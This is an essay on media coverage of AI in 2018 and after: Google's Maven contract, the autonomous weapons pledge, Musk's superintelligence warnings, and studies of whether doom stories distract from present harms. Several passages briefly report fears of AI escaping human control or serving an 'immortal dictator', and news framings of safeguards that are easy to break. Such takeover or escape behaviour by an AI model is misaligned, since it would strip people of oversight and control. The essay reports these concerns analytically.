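Pichai published Google's AI principles on 7 June. He listed four kinds of work Google would not do: technology likely to cause overall harm, weapons and other technology whose main purpose was to injure people, surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms", and anything that broke international law or human rights. The company would keep working with the military in other areas, and Greene mentioned cybersecurity, productivity tools and healthcare.

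CBS News' headline, *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*, overstated the pledge, because Pichai had ruled out only some surveillance. The article itself was more sceptical, and noted that Pichai had not explained how anyone would hold Google to the principles. The headline of Kelleher (2018), *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, was more accurate. Maven itself shows how vague the principles were. Google had always maintained that the software was for "non-offensive uses", which would mean that its main purpose was not to injure anyone. A manager who accepted that description could have approved the same contract again under the new rules.

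### The pledge

Six weeks later, on 18 July, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute announced the institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) at an AI conference in Stockholm. Its signatories agreed that a machine should never be left to decide whether to kill someone. They promised not to develop, make, trade or use lethal autonomous weapons, or to support anyone else in doing so, and called on governments to pass laws against them. They gave a moral reason, that nobody may be to blame when a machine kills, and a practical one, that such weapons could set off an arms race and become tools of oppression when combined with surveillance. The open letters of 2015 and 2017 had asked governments to act, but the pledge also committed the signatories themselves.

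TechCentral.ie's *AI experts promise not to develop autonomous weapons… again* (2018) missed that difference and said industry leaders had made the same promise a year before.

The number of signatories varies by outlet and date. The institute's press release, Conn (2018), *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge*, lists more than 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals. TechCentral.ie reported 150 companies, and WHYY's *AI innovators take pledge against autonomous killer weapons*, a copy of a report by the American broadcaster NPR, lists more than 170 organisations. The list stayed open, so later figures are higher. Kumar (2018), *FLI July, 2018 Newsletter*, reports 220 organisations and 2,800 people by 4 August, and the institute's page now shows 5,218 signatures.

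Conn's release listed Musk in the middle of the signatories, after a British member of parliament, but newsrooms put him first. The Verge's headline began with Musk and the founders of DeepMind, and DSIAC, a Pentagon information centre, reposted the story the next month as *Elon Musk, Google DeepMind Founders, and Others Sign Pledge* (2018). MIT Technology Review opened its item with the same names in the same order. Fortune's *Top AI Researchers—Including Elon Musk—Pledge to Never, Ever Help Anyone* (Meyer, 2018), whose full headline ended with "Make Killer Robots", wrongly called Musk a researcher. Its photograph showed the Canadian prime minister looking at a military robot in Latvia.

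Meyer also wrote that 26 countries, including China, had endorsed "the proposed ban on killer robots". Conn had written more cautiously that they supported "some type of ban". China had said in April that it wanted to ban the use of such weapons, but not their development.

### Was Maven a killer robot?

Conn defined lethal autonomous weapons as systems that can "identify, target, and kill a person" without a human making the final decision. She excluded "today's drones, which are under human control", and systems that only defend against other weapons. Maven, as Google described it, clearly falls outside this definition. It identified objects for a person to review, but could not choose targets or fire at them. Even if an analyst used its output to plan a strike, people would still have ordered and carried out the strike.

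DeepMind, which shared a parent company with Google, signed the pledge while Google still had eight months of work left on Maven. Under Conn's definition, the pledge and the Maven work did not conflict.

The press nevertheless told the two stories together. The Outline's *AI developers promise they won't automate murder, with one notable exception* moves from the pledge to Maven, which it describes as a system to "identify potential targets". MIT Technology Review put Google's promise not to make weapons under the heading "Peace movement". The Verge handled the connection best. Its story, which MacSurfer (2018) copied, called Google's work "non-lethal AI drone tools" and mentioned it only as an example of protest that had changed a company's behaviour. That link is fair, as is Asaro's argument that one technology might lead to the other. But a reader who saw only headlines in June and July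 could easily have concluded that Google had been building killer robots and had promised to stop.

### Objections to the pledge

The Outline called the arms industry a "notable exception" to the pledge. Northrop Grumman, Boeing, General Atomics and Textron, which together had 66 per cent of the American military drone market, did not sign. Most of the signatories were academics and scientists, and a company that broke the pledge would face only bad publicity. The pledge also did not cover other harmful uses of AI, such as the facial recognition software that Amazon sold to police.

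The Verge noted that autonomous weapons are hard to define. A gun turret that picks out people to shoot and waits for approval has a human in the loop, but if that human approves every suggestion without thinking, it hardly differs from a turret without one. Scharre told The Verge that most governments already agreed with the pledge's main promise, and that at least 30 countries had human-supervised autonomous weapons to shoot down rockets and missiles. "The real debate is in the middle space," he said, and he found the press release ambiguous about it. He wanted AI researchers to spend more time explaining their concerns to policymakers.

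Conn's definition already excludes the missile defences, so Scharre's 30 countries are not a problem for it, but the turret is. The arms makers had not signed the pledge, but Tegmark wanted it to stigmatise the weapons, as the world had stigmatised biological ones, and a stigma can work on people who never sign. Supporters could also point to KAIST, a South Korean university. Dozens of researchers had threatened to boycott it that spring over its work with a defence company, and its president promised not to develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control". Public pressure had worked on Google too. But a university and a consumer technology company care what AI researchers think of them because they need to hire them, and it is less clear that Northrop Grumman cares.

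### Counting killer robots

The best count available points to 2015, rather than 2018, as the year of the killer robot in the press. For *Contending Frames*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) searched 7.9 million articles published by 325 American news sources between 2012 and 2020. They found 125,567 that mentioned AI and checked these for four frames.

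| Frame | Articles, 2012–2020 | Year its share of AI articles peaked |
|---|---|---|
| Competition, such as an "arms race" | 1,702 | 2015 |
| World without work | 688 | 2015 |
| Economic gold rush | 670 | 2018 |
| Killer robots | 480 | 2015 |

The killer-robot frame appeared in about 0.4 per cent of the AI articles. In 2015, when campaigners against the weapons were especially active, it was almost as common as the competition frame. Imbrie and colleagues thought that *Slaughterbots* might explain a smaller rise in 2017, but they found no peak for Maven or the pledge. The frame's share fell because AI coverage overall was growing, but the number of killer-robot articles did not fall. There were 96 in 2020, compared with an average of 53 a year over the whole period.

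The low percentage calls for some caution. Press-release services such as PR Newswire supplied more than 40 per cent of the AI articles, and product announcements seldom mention killer robots. The New York Times, with only 3 per cent of the AI articles, had 121 of the 480. The sample also left out The Verge and the Washington Post, which both covered the pledge. When the researchers read 250 articles to check the search, they found six that it should have counted under one of the frames but had missed. If that rate held, the search missed about 3,000 articles, nearly as many as the 3,207 it found.

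The "killer robots" frame also included articles about other subjects, because it counted any article that mentioned AI along with a term from a list that included "autonomy", "threat to humanity" and "existential risk". A story about superintelligence could qualify without mentioning weapons. Imbrie and colleagues found that Musk was the person mentioned most often in these articles. That may partly reflect his part in the open letters and the pledge, but he also often talked about existential risk, so the search terms would have favoured him. Google was the most mentioned organisation both here and in the competition frame, which suggests that its size and fame mattered at least as much as Maven.

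### Military AI since 2018

Google's weapons pledge lasted less than seven years. Pillai (2025), in *Talk Is Easy*, reported in the Indian magazine Open that on 4 February 2025 the company removed its list of things it would not do with AI. Google cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", as quoted in the newsletter Memorandum. In April 2026 it signed a classified agreement that lets the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful government purpose". Employees protested again, but Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, judged that their leverage appeared limited this time.

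Maven continued without Google and became much closer to what the protesters had feared. Newsweek reported in November 2026 that the system, by then built by the software company Palantir, had helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war on Iran that began that February. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, while Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The system reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that a human makes the final decision, and that he does not know what role, if any, Claude played in that strike. If a human does make the final decision, Maven is still not a lethal autonomous weapon by the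 pledge's definition. At more than 1,000 targets a day, though, that person may have little time to do more than approve, which was The Verge's concern about the gun turret.

Governments have still not agreed on a treaty. A UN conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with a decision to work on a possible accord until 2028, but no commitment to binding rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes Tegmark's complaint that countries had agreed "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year". Activists told the agency that armed drones able to choose their own targets had already appeared in a few conflicts, though not on a large scale. Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* that Russia had blocked formal negotiations, while CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more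 talks* (2026) blamed both Russia and the United States. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can stop a treaty.

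## Did Musk's warnings about superintelligence crowd out near-term harms?

Musk signed the weapons pledge in July, but most of his own warnings in 2018 were about superintelligence. Between late February and early April he gave the press three occasions to report them: a quarrel on Twitter, a talk at SXSW and a documentary. Critics complained that such stories drew attention away from harm AI was already doing. Researchers have since counted articles and run experiments on readers, and most of their results go against the complaint.

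### The quarrel with Steven Pinker

Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, told a Wired podcast in February that Musk did not act as if he believed his own warnings. If Musk were serious, Pinker said, he would stop building self-driving cars, the first advanced AI that most people would see. Pinker said Musk plainly did not expect his cars to drive across pavements and parks "mowing people down".

Musk replied on 27 February that even Pinker did not understand the difference between narrow AI, such as a car, and general AI, which could do any kind of mental work. General AI, he wrote, has "a million times more compute power and an open-ended utility function". A utility function is a mathematical statement of a system's goal. A car's software has the limited goal of getting somewhere safely, but nobody can list in advance everything a system might do to pursue an open-ended goal.

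Morris (2018), in *Elon Musk Blasts Harvard's Steven Pinker Over Comments*, took Musk's side in Fortune and called Pinker's remark "deeply silly". Musk's distinction between cars and general AI answers the charge of hypocrisy, since someone can sell the first and still fear the second. It does not show that general AI is likely, and Musk wrote about it in the present tense although nobody had built it. He also did not address Pinker's better point, that engineers design cars to avoid people and would take similar care with something more powerful.

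Both men used the self-driving car as their example of harmless AI. Less than three weeks later, a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg. Morris did at least mention a near-term danger, reminding readers that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, expected AI designed for hacking and social manipulation within a few years.

### "Far more dangerous than nukes"

Jonathan Nolan interviewed Musk at SXSW on 11 March. Nolan co-created *Westworld*, a science-fiction television series in which people abuse conscious machines, with disastrous results. In *Our Last Innovation?*, the festival's own account, Preliasco (2018) thought Nolan was a fitting choice.

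Musk said that AI "scares the hell out of me" and that it was far more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He said narrow AI would lead to lost jobs and better weapons but was "not a species-level risk", whereas superintelligence was. He wanted "a public body that has insight and then oversight" to confirm that everyone was developing AI safely. He also forecast that self-driving cars would be 100 to 200 per cent safer by the end of 2019, presumably meaning two or three times as safe as human drivers.

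His main evidence was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that had beaten the world's best players of the board game Go. AlphaGo was narrow AI, so its success showed how quickly software could master one game, but it didn't show that software would soon master everything.

Three reports show which parts of the talk the press repeated: Syrmopoulos's *Elon Musk Warns 'AI Is Far More Dangerous Than Nukes'*, republished by Eurasia Review; Lepitak's (2018) *Elon Musk says AI threat greater than nuclear warheads*, in the marketing magazine The Drum; and a brief from CIO Dive, a news site for technology managers.

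| Report | Headline | Narrow AI "not a species-level risk" | Call for oversight | Self-driving cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syrmopoulos | More dangerous than nukes | In the text | In the text | Absent |
| Lepitak | Greater threat than nuclear warheads | Absent | In the text | On the road by next year |
| CIO Dive | Musk's fear of AI | Absent | In the text | 100–200% safer by the end of 2019 |

All three headlines reported Musk's fear but not that it was limited to superintelligence. Two of the reports left this out of the text as well, so readers of The Drum could have concluded that Musk thought all AI, including the software on their phones, was more dangerous than a nuclear warhead. Lepitak did mention that another speaker, the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly, disagreed with Musk and thought AI would do good if people used it for that purpose.

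Musk's forecast about cars was the easiest of his claims to check, but it did not appear in any of the three headlines. The forecast was wrong. At the end of 2019, Tesla was still selling driver assistance that a person had to supervise.

CIO Dive's brief also shows how a warning about superintelligence can bring other dangers into the news. After summarising Musk's remarks, it covered biased software and an estimate that AI would disrupt 1.4 million American jobs by 2026. A site for technology managers might have reported on those subjects anyway, but Musk's remarks prompted this story.

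### The immortal dictator

On 6 April Musk promoted Chris Paine's documentary *Do You Trust This Computer?* on Twitter and told his followers they could watch it free until Sunday night. In the film, Musk warns that a person who built a "godlike" superintelligence could rule the world as "an immortal dictator from which we can never escape".

Ducharme (2018), in *Elon Musk Is Railing Against AI Again*, covered Musk's warning about a dictator for Fortune. The headline continued "This Time, He Brought Frankenstein Into It", because Musk had also tweeted a line from Mary Shelley's novel in which the monster claims to be its maker's master. Frankenstein's monster turns on the man who made it, while the dictator is a person who stays in control of the machine and uses it against everyone else. The dictator warning is therefore closer to malicious use, the subject of February's report, than to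 a machine rebellion. Ducharme quoted both warnings and mentioned "possible misuse", but the headline referred only to Frankenstein.

### The complaint about distraction

By then several writers were objecting to this kind of story. On 25 February, five days after the malicious use report, a comment piece in The Guardian (2018) said a conspiracy theorist might suspect that someone had arranged the obsession with a "highly speculative future" to divert attention from the AI that a few powerful corporations already controlled. The Observer ran a column by Kenan Malik the same day, under a headline calling for less worry about robots and more about "techno panic". *The need for an intelligent debate about artificial intelligence* (Malik, 2018) nevertheless began with the report's scenario of a cleaning robot blowing up a finance minister.

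Toby Walsh, who had helped organise the 2017 letter on autonomous weapons, had the same difficulty in April. In a Guardian article that also ran in Gulf News as *It's not too late to save the world from killer robots*, he wrote that he was worried about "stupid AI", not the Terminator. He opened by comparing himself to Sarah Connor, the heroine of the *Terminator* films. The comparison was a way to interest readers in a weapon that armies might soon have, so it served more to draw attention to a near-term harm than to distract from it.

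The House of Lords' *AI in the UK*, a select committee report published on 16 April 2018, records complaints from researchers who gave evidence that sensational reporting drew attention away from more immediate problems and toward remote threats such as superintelligence. The committee itself thought that coverage of AI was important and only occasionally sensationalist.

The best-known version of this argument is *'The discourse is unhinged'* (Schwartz 2018), which the Guardian published in July. Schwartz blamed social media for "AI influencers" who only paraphrased Musk. His main source was Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, who had watched reporters turn modest Facebook research on chatbots into what he called "sensationalized crap". *The unhinged discourse around AI*, a post on the blog Memex, reproduces a passage in which Lipton calls such stories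 an "AI misinformation epidemic". Lipton also told Schwartz that policymakers were meeting to discuss the rights of robots when they should have been discussing discrimination by algorithms.

Lipton complained that stories were inaccurate and that they displaced attention to discrimination, and these complaints need different evidence. Anyone can check a story's accuracy by comparing it with the research. To establish displacement, a critic has to show that without such stories there would have been more coverage of discrimination, or more concern about it.

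Superintelligence could plausibly crowd out near-term harms in the press because a journalist on a tight deadline might well choose the more vivid story. One expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that writers such as Nick Bostrom and Max Tegmark tell such vivid stories about superintelligence that it becomes "a very easy thing to talk about", whether or not it is the greatest risk.

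*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into three steps. Its proponents must show that an effect such as hype about AI exists, that talk of existential risk caused it, and that it drew attention away from present harms. The second step is often the weakest. For example, the paper suggests that the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment boom that critics blame on talk of extinction. Testing the argument on the press of 2018 would start with counting how often coverage mentioned Musk.

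### Counting Musk in the British press

*An Industry-Led Debate*, a December 2018 study by Brennen and Nielsen for Oxford's Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, analysed 760 articles about AI that six British news outlets published between January and August. Musk came up in 88 of them, or about 12 per cent.

More than half of the 88 articles that mentioned Musk were in MailOnline, the Daily Mail's website, which published 172 of the 760 articles. He therefore came up in more than a quarter of MailOnline's AI coverage, but in no more than about 7 per cent of the 588 articles from the other five outlets. His warnings probably took up even less of the coverage, because an article that mentioned him could be about Tesla or name him only in passing.

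Most of the space went to companies. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018), the press release for the study, reports that nearly 60 per cent of the news articles were prompted by industry news, such as a new product or an announcement. The products it mentions include smartphones, running shoes and sex robots. A third of the sources came from industry, mostly chief executives and other senior managers. That was nearly twice as many as from universities and six times as many as from government.

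Product news is more likely than superintelligence to have crowded out near-term harms in these outlets, if anything did. Brennen and Nielsen found plenty of exaggeration, but they mainly criticised coverage that repeated companies' claims about AI's value. Journalists presented AI as a solution to problems from cancer to coffee delivery and seldom asked whether something else would work better. Brennen noted that newsrooms had been cutting specialist reporting, including science and technology. Reporters without a specialism may find it hard to challenge a press release, and may find a quotation from Musk just as convenient to use.

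Musk was himself a chief executive with products to sell, so his warnings were partly an example of industry's influence on the news. Unlike a product launch, however, they included a call for public oversight. Brennen and Nielsen thought most coverage treated AI as a private commercial matter and left little room for public action.

The distraction argument also assumes a fixed amount of attention. That assumption holds for a front page on a given day, but less so for a year like 2018, when coverage of AI was growing. In *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, Nguyen and Hekman (2022) collected 3,098 articles published by the New York Times, the Guardian, Wired and Gizmodo between January 2010 and May 2021, and found that the number of articles about AI peaked in 2018.

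### Ethics and threat in American newspapers

Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019), in *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, found that doom stories and stories about present harms both became more common. If doom stories had displaced the others, stories about present harms should have become rarer. The researchers coded a sample of 399 articles published in five American newspapers between January 2009 and 16 September 2018. Ethics came up in 8.1 per cent of the 2017 articles and 26.8 per cent of the 2018 articles. Threat, which they coded as a separate topic, also reached a record in 2018.

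These percentages are based on a small number of articles. Chuan and colleagues do not list the yearly totals in their text, but they can be calculated from other figures. Business was the main topic of 51 articles (41.5 per cent) in 2017, which implies a total of 123, and of 43 articles (30.3 per cent) in 2018, which implies 142. The same calculation for every year since 2009 gives totals that add up to exactly 399. Articles on ethics therefore rose from about 10 to about 38. That increase is too large to be explained by sampling chance, though the 2018 share is uncertain by about seven percentage points either way.

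The increase was also fairly shallow. Chuan and colleagues found that most articles touching on ethics raised a general worry about privacy or misuse in the headline, introduction or conclusion without going into detail. Ethics was the main topic of only 25 articles in the decade, compared with 34 for threat and 143 for business. By that measure the critics had a point, since newspapers devoted somewhat more articles to AI as a threat than to its ethics. Business was a far more common topic than either, as it was in Britain.

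The coders also rated how specifically each article described the risks it mentioned. Misuse, ethical problems, job losses, privacy and the technology's shortcomings scored highest, all above any benefit of AI. Threats to human existence scored low. This is unsurprising, because a reporter can describe a privacy scandal in detail but has no case of superintelligence to describe. The risks mentioned most often were technical shortcomings, job losses and privacy.

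Well over half of the articles available to the researchers came from the New York Times, so the sample is weak evidence about tabloids or television. The coders' threat category also covered more than superintelligence. But Nguyen and Hekman's larger sample shows a similar growth in concern about existing AI. More than half of their articles referred to at least one of four risks: biased data, surveillance, cybercrime or cyberwar, and false information. Bias was the most common, and references to these risks became more frequent over the decade. They identified these references using a list of words such as "privacy" and "racism", so the count includes passing mentions. The count also left out existential risk, whereas Fast and Horvitz's list included loss of control but not surveillance or bias.

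### Testing readers

The complaint returned after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. *Nature* ran a 2023 editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", and a philosopher replied in *Big bang, low bar*. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) then tested part of the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain.

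Participants were assigned to four groups. One read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a catastrophic threat, another read five about immediate harms such as bias, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in subject but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

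People who read the catastrophe headlines thought AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their concern about immediate harms did not fall. In the first experiment it rose by 0.18 points, perhaps because bad news about AI in one respect made people more suspicious of it in others, but the third experiment gave only weak support for this rise.

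One result did favour the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi were testing many hypotheses, so a few striking results were likely by chance. After they corrected for this, the drop narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. They repeated the test in the third and largest experiment, with 4,800 people, and found no drop. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

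This is good evidence that a few doom headlines do not stop readers from caring about bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of such headlines, since participants saw five and answered immediately. Hoes and Gilardi also tested only readers. An editor who runs a story about Musk may have to drop one about facial recognition, and a survey experiment like theirs cannot detect that.

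Officials and funders also have limited time and money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts that the experiments are evidence against individual readers being distracted, but considers the question open for institutions. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible. Lipton's complaint about policymakers discussing robot rights was similar, and neither the article counts nor the experiments refute it.

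### Existential risk in later coverage

Newspapers had more reason to write about extinction after 2018, especially in May 2023, when leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Even so, extinction remained a small part of the news. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) gathered 42,853 English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find the 16,312 that reported harms or risks and to sort each into one or more categories.

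| Category | Share of articles reporting harm | Share of all AI articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% | 19.3% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% | 12.5% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance | 14.2% | 5.4% |
| Content safety, such as child abuse material | 8.3% | 3.2% |
| Existential | 7.2% | 2.8% |
| Environmental | 1.9% | 0.7% |

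The last column is calculated from the researchers' totals. Existential risk had a 2.8 per cent share of all AI articles, smaller than the share for mentions of Musk in Britain in 2018. However, Brennen and Nielsen counted any reference to Musk, whatever the article was about, while Allaham and colleagues counted coverage of existential risk, including articles that didn't mention him. The true shares could be somewhat different because GPT-4o made mistakes, and the researchers kept only categories in which it had found at least 70 per cent of the examples that people had marked. The gap between existential and societal risks is too wide for such errors to explain.

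The environment is the only category that might partly support the critics. Articles on existential risk outnumbered those on AI's use of energy and water by almost four to one, although data centres were already consuming both. That does not show that existential risk displaced environmental coverage, and both were minor topics compared with jobs and privacy.

Existential risk appeared in 9.1 per cent of the harm articles from right-leaning outlets and 6.8 per cent of those from left-leaning ones. A 2025 paper by the same researchers, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, examines this difference more closely and covers six countries. Its category for failures and limitations of AI systems, which combines extinction with everyday malfunctions, accounted for 20 per cent of the American articles that reported harms. Within that category, right-leaning American outlets concentrated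 on AI that might annihilate humanity or escape human control, while left-leaning ones wrote about AI that did not work well enough, such as a ChatGPT whose safeguards were easy to break.
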